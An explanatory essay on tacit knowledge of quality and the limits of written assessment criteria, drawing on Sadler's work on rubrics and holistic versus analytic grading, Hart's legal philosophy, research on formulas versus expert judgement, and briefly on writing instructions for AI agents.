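# Tacit Knowledge of Quality and the Limits of Written Assessment Criteria

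## What are criteria, standards and tacit knowledge of quality?

Tacit knowledge of quality is the ability to tell good work from poor work without being able to fully explain the difference. Teachers, editors, art critics and managers all rely on it, but it causes problems when they have to tell someone else in writing what to produce. Researchers on university grading have debated this problem for decades, mostly in connection with scoring guides. More recently, people who give work to AI systems have run into it too.

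Suppose a manager asks an analyst for a report on whether the company should open a second warehouse. The brief has four requirements: at most ten pages, a source for every figure, a comparison of at least three sites, and a recommendation at the end. The analyst delivers nine pages that satisfy all four. The manager decides the report is not good enough to send to the board, but cannot immediately say why when the analyst asks. An hour later she can give one reason. The decision depends almost entirely on how long the lease on the present building will run, and the report covers the lease in half a sentence on page seven, after two pages on loading bays. She had not thought to ask that important topics get more space. She suspects something else is wrong too, but still cannot name it.

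The case is imaginary, but university teachers will recognise it. D. Royce Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) describes markers who find that a piece of work does well on every listed criterion but still seems only mediocre overall. Sadler drew this from conversations with academics, so it shows that this happens but not how often. He worked on assessment at Griffith University in Brisbane and also supplied much of the vocabulary of the debate.

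A *criterion*, in his usage, is a property used to judge a piece of work. Sourcing and the range of sites are both criteria in the manager's brief. A *standard* is a definite level of quality used as a fixed reference point, such as "good enough for the board". People often swap the two words, which hides the difference between them. The manager can tell the analyst that proportion counts without telling him how well proportioned a report has to be. The page limit is both a criterion and a standard, since it names a property and sets a level, but that works only because anyone can count pages.

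A *rubric* is a written scoring guide, usually a grid with a row for each criterion, a column for each level of performance, and a description in each cell. In a rubric for warehouse reports, the row for evidence might run from "few figures have sources" to "every figure has a reliable source".

*Analytic grading* means judging each preset criterion separately and then combining the results, often with a formula. In the version that Sadler calls "rate-weight-sum", the marker multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products. If the manager gave evidence a weight of 0.4, and coverage and clarity 0.3 each, and the report scored 9, 9 and 8 out of 10, the total would be 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.7, which would indicate a strong report. In *holistic grading*, the judge first assesses the quality of the work as a whole and then gives reasons. The manager did this. She still mentioned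 criteria in her reasons, but they came to mind as she read the report. Proportion was an *emergent criterion*, one that a judge recognises as relevant only on meeting a particular piece of work.

Many markers mix the two methods. In *Problems with grading rubrics for complex assignments*, Hendricks (2013) describes reading a philosophy essay, forming an impression of its grade, and then checking that impression against a rubric, but refusing to score each row and total the points.

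*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated. Philosophers since Michael Polanyi have argued about whether it can be stated. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, observed that teachers often find it hard to describe exactly what they are hoping for but have little difficulty recognising a student's fine performance. He wrote that when teachers mark together and exchange student work, this ability becomes a kind of "guild knowledge" that members share and outsiders cannot easily acquire.

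*We kind of try to merge our own experience with the objectivity* (Orr, 2010) reports interviews with twelve experienced fine art lecturers at six English universities. Many of their sentences trail off. One lecturer, trying to explain what good work has, mentioned the maker's "genuine relationship to the work" before giving up with "can't quite work out how to say it". The transcripts are weak evidence that the knowledge cannot be put into words, because people also trail off in interviews about things they could explain with a day's notice. They are better evidence that lecturers find it easier to judge work than to explain their judgements.

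*Connoisseurship* is the ability, gained through experience of many cases, to discern quality in a kind of work. That experience can be quite ordinary. Sadler (2009), in *Beyond feedback*, points out that teachers typically make hundreds of judgements of quality a year. From these they learn how widely work varies in quality, and which pieces are about equally good despite looking nothing alike. A manager who has read two hundred board reports knows both things, while an analyst who has written four knows them poorly or not at all. She could share some of her experience by showing him last year's report on another depot and telling him that the new one should be as good. The old report would then be an *exemplar*, an actual piece of work chosen to show a particular level of quality.

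### Open-ended and checkable work

The dispute concerns *open-ended work*, which has no single correct answer. Sadler calls it "divergent", and his examples include essays, field reports, studio designs, clinical consultations and client interviews. Two warehouse reports could be equally good even if they differ in structure, and even in what they recommend.

Sadler explicitly leaves out one class of work that looks open-ended. Suppose students have to devise a strategy for solving some class of technical problems and may design it however they like. The teacher then assesses its effectiveness (does it solve the problems?), efficiency (how much time and other overhead does it need?) and robustness (does it cope with difficult test cases?). The teacher can judge each of these by counting, measuring or using a standard test procedure. As long as nothing else about the solution has value, Sadler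 writes, the criteria "effectively exhaust the meaning of 'quality' in the context", and he does not object to them.

The disputed cases differ from the rest because their measurable criteria leave out something that people care about, not because they allow freedom of design. This can easily happen. A piece of software may pass every test and run fast, but colleagues who have to maintain it for ten years will also care whether they can follow it, so some of its quality is back in dispute. Most real work has both measurable and disputed qualities. Anyone can check the arithmetic and the sources in the warehouse report, but people may still disagree about whether it would help a board to decide.

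Sadler's 1989 article distinguished sharp criteria from fuzzy ones. A sharp criterion has an abrupt boundary, such as the one between a correct and an incorrect answer. A fuzzy criterion, such as originality, varies continuously from one extreme to the other, and its meaning depends on the context. Sadler added that when work is judged on fuzzy criteria, there is often no independent way to confirm the judgement. A second reader doesn't provide one, even if the two readers have never spoken, because the method is still to ask a competent reader. A computer program that compared two essays by counting commas and uncommon words would be using a different method. If a manager and a deputy disagree about the quality of a report, they can argue or ask a third person, but they have no instrument to consult.

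This is equally awkward for those who think a formula yields the true grade and those who think a connoisseur perceives it. Sadler's comparison of the two methods presupposes a "true" appraisal for both to approximate, and he grants that this begs the question of what such an appraisal could be.

### Why universities adopted written criteria

Holistic grading is older than marking by criteria of quality, an idea Sadler traces to the psychologist Cyril Burt in 1920. Sadler notes that B. M. D. Cast called the method "analytic" in 1939. Both were concerned with school compositions, and the aim was to get markers to agree with one another rather than to help pupils improve.

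From the 1920s onwards, studies of holistic marking repeatedly found weaknesses. Markers give a middling essay a lower mark when it follows a run of excellent ones. They let what they know of a student's character influence the grade, and they become more lenient or more severe as they work through a large pile. Sadler, who wants holistic grading to return, accepts all this but sees little reason to expect the smaller judgements within an analytic scheme to be free of the same effects.

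University teachers in many fields graded holistically until the mid-1990s, then moved steadily towards analytic schemes with written criteria. By 2009 some institutions had made such schemes compulsory. One reason for the change was that applying the same template to every student seemed fair. Students who knew the criteria beforehand could shape their work to fit the task, and could see afterwards how the teacher had reached the grade. Fixed criteria also let teachers grade without ranking students, so a grade did not depend on who else had enrolled. Governments and agencies wanted results to be comparable between institutions and countries, so that students could transfer their credits.

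Even critics praise these aims. Bloxham, in *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, calls the intentions behind the system "admirable" but argues that its procedures are poorly suited to the learning that universities assess and to how professionals judge. Orr adds a social reason for the aims. Connoisseurship had come to suggest elitism and mystery when universities were trying to explain themselves to new groups of students, and large classes meant that lecturers could no longer pass on unwritten expectations through long personal contact. The analyst has a similar grievance, because a manager who rejects his work and cannot say why seems to him much like one who is being arbitrary.

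### Delegation to an AI agent

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, usually with further training in following instructions. An *agent* is an AI system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. For example, it might search a company's files, do calculations, and then draft and revise a report. A *prompt* is the text used to instruct the agent. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* describes prompts as instructions for one-off tasks and contrasts them with skills, which a user writes once and reuses.

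A *skill file* is a reusable text document that an agent loads to learn how to do a kind of task. In Agent Skills, a format that the AI company Anthropic developed and later released as an open standard, a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions with a name and a short description. The agent starts with only the names and descriptions of its skills, and reads a skill's full instructions when a task matches it. The folder may also hold templates and reference material, so a manager could include three good old reports. Those reports would be exemplars, which are distinct from *written instructions*, meaning everything the agent is told in prose about the work wanted.

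Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. The company's *Building agents with Skills* compares an agent to a mathematical genius working out somebody's taxes from first principles, when most people would prefer a professional who had filed thousands of returns. Anthropic is explaining its own product, but its diagnosis is close to Sadler's. In place of the professional's experience, the agent mainly gets a document, and it is an open question how much of that experience a document can convey.

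If the manager gives the warehouse brief to an agent, she may well get back nine pages that meet all four requirements but that she does not want to send to the board. Her position is similar to before, with two differences. The analyst can learn in casual conversation what the board liked last time, while an agent has only the information about this that somebody has made available to it. But the agent's model learned from far more reports than any analyst will ever read, so it may need less explanation of what a decent report looks like.

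### Three claims

The case against written criteria runs together three claims that are worth keeping apart, because a person could accept one and reject the others.

Lists of criteria are incomplete. Sadler collected more than fifty criteria for written composition from published sources, from accuracy to flair, while the usual lists have seven to ten. Any list of manageable length is therefore a sample, and eventually the quality of a piece of work will depend on something the list leaves out, as the warehouse report's depended on proportion. Sadler later proposed a test. A set of criteria is sufficient if nobody can find or construct an outstanding work that fails to excel on all of them, or a work that is strong on all of them and yet not good. Few lists would pass. A defender of rubrics can accept this and simply add proportion to the next brief. But adding criteria will not be enough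 if, as Sadler also holds, some cannot be put into words.

A separate claim is that *criteria cannot fix a level*. Suppose the manager does add a line to the brief, asking the analyst to give most space to whatever the decision depends on, and he comes back with a full page on the lease. Her new sentence does not settle whether a page is enough, and a longer one would not either, if Sadler is right that the meaning of words such as "clear" and "adequate" shifts with the work being judged. This claim could be true of a list with nothing missing and false of a list full of gaps, since a criterion such as the ten-page limit does fix its level. The natural way to test it is to see whether different judges, using the same words, draw the line in the same place.

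The strongest claim is that *quality must be shown*, meaning that people can learn someone else's standard only through judged examples. This does not follow from the other two claims. Examples might fail where words do, or an afternoon of talking through a draft might succeed where a brief and an old report had both failed. Sadler himself is somewhat cautious. In 1989 he held that neither descriptions nor exemplars are sufficient alone, and recommended using them together. In *Beyond feedback* he called concrete examples "probably indispensable" for teaching concepts such as quality, but still wanted shared language alongside them. Without that language, an analyst who received last year's depot report as an example might conclude that the board liked it for its short paragraphs.

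## Why does Sadler argue that words cannot fix a standard?

Sadler's argument about levels began with a worry, set out in 1989, that teachers keep their standards mostly in their heads, as guild knowledge, and that standards kept there shift. The range of quality in a pile of work strongly influences teachers, who typically find it hard to judge one piece without reference to the others. They tacitly admit this when they look through a sample before grading, to get a feel for what will count as barely satisfactory and what as excellent this time. Even this survey does not remove the effects of reading order that studies of holistic marking had found. Sadler concluded that a teacher's standard lies dormant and pliable until fresh marking gives it shape again. Published criteria don't seem to stop teachers from comparing students with one another. *Mark my words* (2011), a study of grading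 in British universities, found that such comparisons remained an important part of grading even where criteria were published.

A standard that stays in the teacher's head harms students in two ways. It shifts with the group, so a student can meet it by doing better than her classmates, although teaching is meant to make her expert in some absolute sense. She also has little access to it, so she keeps depending on the teacher to tell her whether her work is good. This dependence matters because, in Sadler's theory of feedback, students improve only if they can judge their work while they are producing it. To do that, they need a concept of quality roughly like the teacher's and some idea of how to close the gap between their work and the standard.

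In 1989 Sadler thought that writing down a standard held in someone's head could partly convey it to others, and he gave a sample description of high-quality writing: the ideas progress logically from a hypothesis to a conclusion, the inferences are plausible, the author keeps some "distance" from the content, and the whole piece "hangs together well". By 2014 he was much more pessimistic about written descriptions, for reasons that count against his own sample.

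### The argument of 2014

Sadler argues that academics can agree completely about the wording of a standard and still disagree about the level it requires. Sadler uses *codification* for any explicit written description meant to capture a standard, from a rubric for a single essay to a national statement of what every graduate in a subject should be able to do. Such descriptions are compact and easy to copy, and it seems that people who share one should apply the same standard. Academics in many countries have spent years agreeing on them, for instance in the Tuning project, part of the Bologna Process of cooperation between European university systems.

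Sadler argued that a text needs two kinds of terms to fix a standard. It needs terms for qualities, such as "integration" or "critical analysis", and terms for how much of each quality the work must have, such as "strong" or "adequate". Neither kind keeps the same meaning from one setting to the next.

Integration, for example, is a criterion that a marker infers from the essay rather than observes directly, and the concept has no clear boundary. If a student asks what it means, the teacher can reply that it is how well a work comes together as a whole and how smoothly its parts combine. This may help the student, but "well" and "smoothly" now need explaining. The explanation also overlaps with other items on the same rubric, such as consistency of focus and progression of ideas, because an essay that wanders is less integrated as a result.

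Terms for amounts are even less precise. One of Sadler's sample grade scales relies on words such as "excellent", "strong", "moderate" and "limited", with hedges such as "generally" and "mostly". "Moderate" must have a lower and an upper limit, but the scale gives neither. Leaving such words out does not solve the problem. A statement that graduates "can demonstrate" skill in communication contains no word for an amount, but skill comes in degrees, so there must be a threshold, which the statement does not give.

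Sadler's central argument is that adding more description cannot fix a standard, because the added words have fuzzy edges or unstated thresholds of their own. Suppose the manager explains that "adequate discussion of the lease" means "enough detail for the board to weigh the main risks". She then has to explain "enough" and "main", and the same problem would recur even if she wrote ten pages. More detail will often make her meaning clearer, but she will never reach a word that needs no interpreting. Sadler therefore thinks the problem lies in the type of term used, however detailed the description is. People who read a free-standing text in different places and years will not reliably find the same level in it, so it cannot serve as a fixed reference point.

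Sadler calls the words for amounts elastic. A department can apply a rubric that asks for "thorough analysis" and "strong support for assertions" to first-year essays, final-year essays and graduate work without changing a word. The rubric will seem to fit each time, because markers expect more of "thorough" in a graduate paper. An essay that landed in the top cell in the first year might land near the bottom if the same student handed it in again four years later. Sadler grants that this flexibility is a strength of language in general. Elastic words cannot fix a level, though, because the level comes from the marker's sense of what such students can do. Somebody who had only the rubric could not tell which course it belonged to. "Outstanding" is perhaps the clearest example, since outstanding work has to stand out from other work, which the rubric does not describe.

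Much simpler words behave the same way. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, imagines two people standing in front of a wall that shows their heights as 1.75 and 1.5 metres. A speaker can properly call the first "the tall one", even if 1.75 metres would not otherwise count as tall for an American man, because the threshold for "tall" depends on the two people being compared.

### A text that does hold a standard

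For contrast, Sadler chose a 109-page industrial standard for eye protectors, AS/NZS 1337.1, which the standards bodies of Australia and New Zealand published in 2010. To test whether a pair of safety glasses has "medium impact resistance", a technician projects a steel ball, nominally 6 mm in diameter, at set points on the lenses and frame. The ball must travel at between 45 and 46.5 metres per second. A lens fails if it cracks right through into two or more pieces, if more than 5 mg of material comes off a part of the surface away from the impact, or if the ball passes through. It also fails if the ball or any fragment touches an eye of the dummy head. The standard has further criteria, such as ventilation and thermal stability, and a product must meet every criterion to pass. Manufacturers may use any design and materials.

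In the eye-protector text, "medium" is only a label for whatever passes the test, so nobody has to interpret it, even though the word is as vague as "moderate". A number alone would not fix the level. If pupils must spell at least 80 per cent of words correctly, the difficulty still depends on whether the teacher chooses words like "cat" or "rhododendron". The eye-protector text fixes a level because it includes the test itself: what to project, how fast, at which points, and which results count as failure. The units mean the same in every laboratory, so "5 mg" needs no further explanation. If two technicians get different results, they can check the speed of the ball.

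People still had to make a value judgement about how much protection is enough. They made it beforehand, in a consultation that included safety experts, manufacturers, users and the public, and the text records their decision. Sadler calls the levels arbitrary in this sense. An employer makes another judgement afterwards, when deciding whether medium resistance is enough for a particular workshop. In between, the technician needs skill but does not have to decide what is good.

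A university could copy this for essays by requiring a minimum number of sources and a maximum average sentence length. Any two clerks would then pass and fail the same essays. The text would fix a standard, but for something few people care about. The contrast therefore depends both on how precise the words are and on whether people accept a measurable stand-in for what they value. A flying steel ball is a fairly good stand-in for the hazards of a workshop, but Sadler saw no way to adapt the method to academic work.

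He also held that the two types of text differ in kind, not just in degree, which may be too strong a claim. By his own account, the eye-protector standard works only for readers who know what steel and velocity are, have the right equipment and know how to use it. Even "nominally 6 mm" relies on engineers sharing some understanding of how far the ball's size may be from 6 mm. If common training can give that phrase a single meaning, a critic might ask why it could not do the same for "adequate".

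Perhaps a word can fix a standard, up to a point, among colleagues who have marked together for years. But they learned the level through that training and use the word only as a reminder, which is close to what Sadler believed. Engineers can also correct a colleague whose training has gone wrong by measuring the ball, while markers have no comparable check. The contrast between engineering and marking remains, but it looks more like a large difference in how much readers must bring to the text, and in how they can check one another, than a difference in kind.

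### What the argument proves

Sadler's argument shows that no wording of this sort picks out exactly one level, but it does not show that the wording allows almost any level. Hersh and Caramazza, in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, describe the idea from 1970s semantic theory that a term's boundary is never a point but a region in which the term gradually stops applying. If the region for "adequate analysis" is narrow, markers will agree about most essays and argue over a few. If it is wide, the phrase will give them little help. The width depends on the markers, so nobody can discover it by examining the words.

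Written standards may be useful even if Sadler is right. Ajjawi, Bearman and Boud (2019), in *Performing standards*, accept much of his criticism. They note that students may understand what a standard means only once they have mastered the material it refers to, and they cite research in which examiners interpreted the same standards differently. But they also see benefits in writing standards down. A written standard gives students something like a road map, which matters most to those who cannot learn the expectations from professional parents. It can be shared between campuses and kept from one year to the next. Colleagues can also scrutinise and argue about a standard once it is on paper.

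Sadler concedes that codifications can name the dimensions that matter and are valuable for planning a curriculum, teaching and assessment. He also accepts that the consultations that produce them can build commitment to the idea of shared standards. But he objects to expecting codifications to keep standards at the same level across markers, places and years.

Stating the context can narrow what a criterion's words mean, but it does not fix the standard. Sadler notes that teachers already try this with phrases such as "for the types of students enrolled in this program". "Strong for a first-year student" is better than "strong" because it restrains the marker who expects a graduate paper, but it is little use to a reader who does not know what first-year students write. It also ties the level to those students, so if next year's intake is weaker, markers using the same words will accept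 weaker work, which is the drifting baseline Sadler complained of in 1989.

The manager would do better to state a purpose. She could ask for a report that lets the board decide without requesting more figures. The required level would then no longer depend on what other analysts produce, and she could find out afterwards whether the board requested any. This partly fixes the vagueness, provided the work has one clear use and she would accept any report that served it. A philosophy essay has no such use, or none that a marker could check.

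Replacing "good" with "better than this essay" may not remove the vagueness from a standard. Kennedy points out that "tall" has no sharp boundary, while "taller than" does not share its vagueness. But the difference is less clear, Kennedy adds, for words such as "good" and "clever", which involve several dimensions at once. If one essay is better argued and the other better written, a teacher still has to interpret "better".

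### Reasonable care

Courts have long worked with standards that are vague on purpose. The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, without spelling out what this involves in every situation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses such standards in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. He starts with a father who wants his son to behave properly in church. The father can state a rule, that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering, or he can take off his own hat and tell the boy that this is the right way to behave. If he gives the example, the boy has to work out what to copy, including whether it matters which hand he uses or how quickly he removes his hat.

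Hart argues that rules run into such doubts too, even though they seem to remove them. If a park bans vehicles, the ban plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates. Guidelines for interpreting rules can reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they also contain general words that need interpreting. Sadler found the same regress in rubrics.

Hart has a second explanation, which Sadler's analysis of words leaves out. People who make a rule cannot foresee every case, so they have not fully decided what they want. Those who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet had perhaps never thought about a child's electric toy car. When one turns up, somebody has to choose between the quiet and the child's pleasure, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite. Sadler writes as though the text fails to convey a standard that already exists, but on Hart's account part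 of the standard may not exist until the case arrives. This fits the manager, who had never settled how much space a lease deserves before she read the report, and so had no decision to pass on.

American judges once tried to replace the standard of reasonable care at railway crossings with a more definite rule. In a case about a driver named Goodman, the Supreme Court remarked that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle. Later, John Pokora drove his truck over a crossing in Springfield, Illinois, where standing box cars hid the main track. He looked and listened, and heard no bell or whistle, but a passenger train struck him. The lower courts ruled against him, and the appeal court relied on Goodman's case.

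In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co*, Cardozo (1934) explained why the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. Drivers rarely get out to look for a train, and doing so is often futile and sometimes dangerous, because a train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds and may arrive just as the driver gets back to his seat. Cardozo limited the earlier ruling that required drivers to get out, and left it to a jury to decide what a reasonable driver would have done. The earlier rule was far more definite than "reasonable care", but at a crossing like Pokora's it could require something that a careful driver would not do.

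Hart comes close to saying that courts gradually define reasonable care in systems where they treat such decisions as precedents. This would resemble a department building up a stock of graded essays. English law limits this process. In 1959 the House of Lords heard the case of a workman injured at a metal foundry, where the employer had protective clothing available but had not told him to wear it. The summary in ICLR's *Haynes v Qualcast (Wolverhampton) Ltd* (1959) classes the standard of care as always a question of fact, and a judge's decision on it as no precedent. Earlier cases establish that the test is reasonable care, but courts must still decide what that requires in each case.

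The legal comparison supports Sadler's view that the words do not set the level by themselves. The legal system still relies on such words, with judges and juries to apply them and higher courts to correct mistakes. One drawback, which students would recognise, is that people may learn what the standard required of them only when a court rules that they have violated it.

Hart explains why some rules need much less of this machinery. A ban on killing works with a few simple exceptions because very little outweighs a human life. The rule of the road works because it matters little which side people drive on, but a great deal that they all know which. The warehouse brief had requirements of both kinds. Almost nothing excuses a figure without a source, and the ten-page limit could have been eleven, as long as the analyst knew it. But the right amount of space for the lease depends on the rest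 of the report and on how the lease affects the decision, so the manager could not have settled it in advance with either kind of rule.

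## Why can criterion-by-criterion scoring misjudge the whole?

Suppose the manager could fix the level of every criterion as exactly as the eye-protector standard fixes impact resistance, so that any two readers would give a report the same scores. Sadler argued in 2009 that adding up those scores would still give some reports the wrong grade. He called this defect *indeterminacy*, meaning that a list of preset criteria and a rule for combining the scores cannot produce a valid grade for every piece of work. He distinguished it from uncertainty and lack of clarity, which the right information can clear up. Removing indeterminacy requires changing the grading system or the problem it is supposed to solve.

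### What markers do with a scoring sheet

Sadler observed that markers usually read the work once, forming an overall view while noticing particular strengths and faults, and fill in most of the scores afterwards. Analytic grading requires them to score the criteria first and work out the grade from those scores. Sadler cites a 1963 account of beginners who chose a total from their general impression and then divided the points among the categories to match it.

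The total of the criterion scores can disagree with the marker's impression of the whole essay. A marker may think an essay is brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, which it must be to get a top total. Some markers accept the total, while others trust their impression and adjust the scores until the total fits. Adjusting the scores makes them uneasy, because a student who found out might call it fudging.

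Sometimes the marker knows exactly why the two differ: the work has an important property that the list leaves out. But by publishing the list, the teacher has in effect promised students that nothing else will count, so the marker is not supposed to use the property or even mention it when explaining the grade. If the manager had bound herself to a scoring sheet in this way, she would have had to give the warehouse report a high score and say nothing about the lease.

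Sadler also noticed problems with the lists of criteria. Criteria that looked distinct beforehand overlap during scoring, so much that one of them seems to add nothing. Teachers use different lists for the same kind of work, and few ask whether the lists would lead to the same grade. Markers often agree on a grade but disagree about the scores for individual criteria, which is a problem for students who want to use those scores to improve.

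These six observations come from conversations with academics, not from a controlled study. Some colleagues recognised an anomaly immediately, others only after Sadler had described it in detail or when they later noticed themselves doing it. Describing the anomaly is a sensible way to uncover a habit that people prefer to hide, but it also risks suggesting the answer. His explanations are easier to trust because readers can check most of them without relying on the conversations.

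### Why the list falls short

Sadler collected fifty-odd criteria for writing, and teachers' comments on student work contained still more. A short list leaves out most of these, and most of them don't matter for most essays. Sadler called the criteria that a judge consciously attends to *manifest* and the rest *latent*. Latent criteria stay in the background until something in the work departs from what the judge expects. For example, a manager wouldn't think to tell an analyst not to insult the chairman, or check for it while reading, but would notice if a report did it.

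An emergent criterion is often a latent one that a particular work has made relevant. This suggests that a short list of criteria may work well for ordinary reports but fail on unusual ones, which are likely to include some of the best.

If the manager tried to list every criterion, many would overlap. Style, rhetoric and persuasiveness are partly the same thing, and changing a piece's vocabulary will probably change its tone too. If a scoring sheet scores focus, structure and coherence separately, a report that wanders loses points three times for what is arguably one fault. A longer list creates more of these overlaps. It also breaks the work into smaller pieces, which Sadler thought makes it harder to work out how the parts fit together.

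Other criteria are hard to name. A marker may sense that something matters but be able to describe it only with a metaphor, especially in a field where people are still inventing new kinds of work. Sadler took from Polanyi the stronger claim that some criteria can never be put into words. The rest of his argument does not depend on that claim, because a list can omit an important criterion that anyone could have written down.

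Even a complete list would not tell the judge when to ignore an item on it. Sadler called the criteria that govern the use of other criteria *metacriteria*. The manager might accept an eleventh page if it explains the lease, but not if it describes more loading bays. Both she and a good analyst know when the page limit can be set aside. Sadler considered this knowledge an important part of creativity, because people who know a genre thoroughly also know when to depart from its conventions. The manager could write the exception down, allowing extra pages for anything the decision depends on. But analysts tend to think everything they write is relevant to the decision, so she would soon need to qualify the exception.

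The warehouse brief fails both parts of Sadler's test, which looks for excellent work that does not excel on every criterion and for poor work that does. The brief lets through the analyst's report, but it would rule out a four-page memo that compared only two sites and showed that the landlord was about to end the lease, even though that memo might be extremely useful to the board. However, whoever applies the test must already be able to recognise excellent work without using the list, so people who doubt that anyone can do this reliably will not find it persuasive.

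Work can also satisfy every criterion and still fail because small faults add up, an explanation Sadler borrowed from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Suppose the manager notices a shortfall only when it reaches half a point, and a report falls 0.4 points short on each of eight criteria. She would find nothing wrong on any single criterion, but the report would be 3.2 points short overall. Adding up sufficiently precise scores would reveal this shortfall, but a checklist of passes would not.

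### Rules for combining scores

The usual rule is the weighted sum, which for n criteria with scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This rule is *compensatory*, meaning a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Suppose two analysts answer the warehouse question, and the manager scores each answer out of 10 on each of four equally weighted criteria.

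| Criterion | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 7 | 10 |
| Coverage of sites | 7 | 10 |
| Clarity | 7 | 9 |
| Answers the question asked | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 31 |

Report B wins by 31 to 28. It surveys the region's warehouses superbly but hardly discusses whether the company needs one. Sadler called sticking to the task a "pre-emptive criterion" because a work has to meet it before its other merits count. His example is a student who is asked to identify a novel's theme and retells the story instead. The retelling may be creditable, but it isn't what the student was asked to do.

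Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If answering the question counts for 35 per cent and the other three criteria share the rest equally, report A wins narrowly. But a report that scored 3 on answering the question and 10 on the other criteria would then get 7.55 out of 10 and beat report A, which gets 7. To make sure that a report scoring 4 on answering the question always loses to report A, the manager would have to give that criterion more than half the weight. A report that scored 10 on answering the question and 5 on the other criteria would then beat report A with more than 7.5, despite its mediocre evidence, coverage and clarity.

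Under a *conjunctive* rule, work earns the grade only if it reaches the minimum for every criterion. If the minimum is 5, only report A passes. Under a *disjunctive* rule, work earns the grade if it reaches the threshold on at least one criterion. If the top grade requires a 9 on any criterion, only report B gets it. Sadler suspected that experienced markers partly think in these ways without knowing it, and may use different rules for different grades, but he did not recommend either rule as a replacement for the sum.

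The example shows that simply adding up the scores, as most schemes do, depends on an assumption the manager would reject. She could still use an explicit rule that handles both reports correctly, such as requiring at least 5 for answering the question and then adding up the scores.

Adding the scores also gives a two-point gain the same weight everywhere on the scale. On the criterion of answering the question, going from 2 to 4 may matter much less than going from 4 to 6, where the report becomes usable. Totals also bunch in the middle. With four criteria scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, one combination of scores gives 40 and 891 give 20, so two markers can disagree on every criterion and still give the same middling total.

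Sadler's more general argument concerns *interactions*, in which the value of one property depends on the level of another. A surprising recommendation is a strength in a well-supported report and a danger in a poorly supported one, so the manager cannot put a value on surprise without looking at the evidence. Six criteria allow 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations. A formula that included every interaction would need 63 weights, counting one for each criterion alone, which is more than anyone could sensibly choose, let alone explain to an analyst.

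Sadler thought holistic judges can take such combinations into account because they respond to the work as a whole. But he admitted that nobody yet knew how many interactions the brain can process. If people can process only three or four, a formula with three or four extra terms might work just as well.

### Formulas that beat experts

Psychologists have found that simple formulas often predict better than experts do, which is a serious objection to having an expert combine the scores. Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons in a 1954 book, and later reviews reached similar conclusions. Grove and Meehl covered 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always equalled or beat informal judgement. The margin was often small. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*,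 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent in studies of health and behaviour. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the formulas can predict well even without good weights. Teachers in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated graduate students the department had admitted a few years earlier. An equally weighted sum of each student's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity correlated at 0.48 with these ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19, although that figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students.

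In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded individual features and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival once a statistical model combined them. Dawes explained such results by saying that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they observe.

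Part of the problem is *noise*, the unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Researchers have replaced a judge with a formula fitted to that judge's past judgements. In a study at the University of Illinois, every such formula predicted students' grades better than the judge it imitated. One explanation is that the formula keeps the judge's weighting of the criteria but applies it consistently. But Dawes and a colleague found that random weights did about as well on average, provided each criterion counted in the right direction. The judges' weightings seem to have added little beyond identifying whether each criterion should raise or lower the predicted grade.

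A sum of separate properties can come very close to the true value even when that value depends only on interactions between them, as long as more of each property always raises the value. In one experiment, participants estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had computed the true value by multiplying each pair of properties and adding the three products, so it consisted entirely of interactions. Participants learned the right answer after each trial, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values. An equally weighted sum of the three properties, which included no interactions, had a correlation of 0.97.

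This evidence supports analytic grading, in which experts score each criterion and a formula combines the scores, because experts are bad at combining them.

### Does the evidence apply to grading?

Sadler knew this research and gave three reasons why it does not carry over to grading. Scores on criteria such as coherence are not proper measurements. The choice of criteria and weights is discretionary. Most importantly, no later event shows whether an essay deserved its grade, so there is no independent outcome against which to check the formula. Dawes describes a study that did have such an outcome, in which bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were correct for 74 per cent of the firms on average, while predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct for 80 per cent.

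The first two reasons are fairly weak. Some of the successful formulas used subjective inputs, including students' ratings of one another's personalities. The choice of weights also often matters less than one might expect. If two criteria are uncorrelated, the totals from doubling the weight of one have a correlation of 0.80 with the totals from doubling the other. Sadler also wrote that experts had consistently outperformed formulas in some situations, but the large reviews are less favorable to experts.

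A better objection is that essay scores can't be checked against a later outcome, but Dawes had partly anticipated it. He discussed choosing graduate students for their eventual professional fulfilment, which nobody could define precisely, or measure for at least twenty years, and he still favoured adding up the relevant criteria. He was extrapolating from cases that people could check to one they could not. This is reasonable if the cases are alike, but fulfilment is still a later outcome, unlike the quality of an essay.

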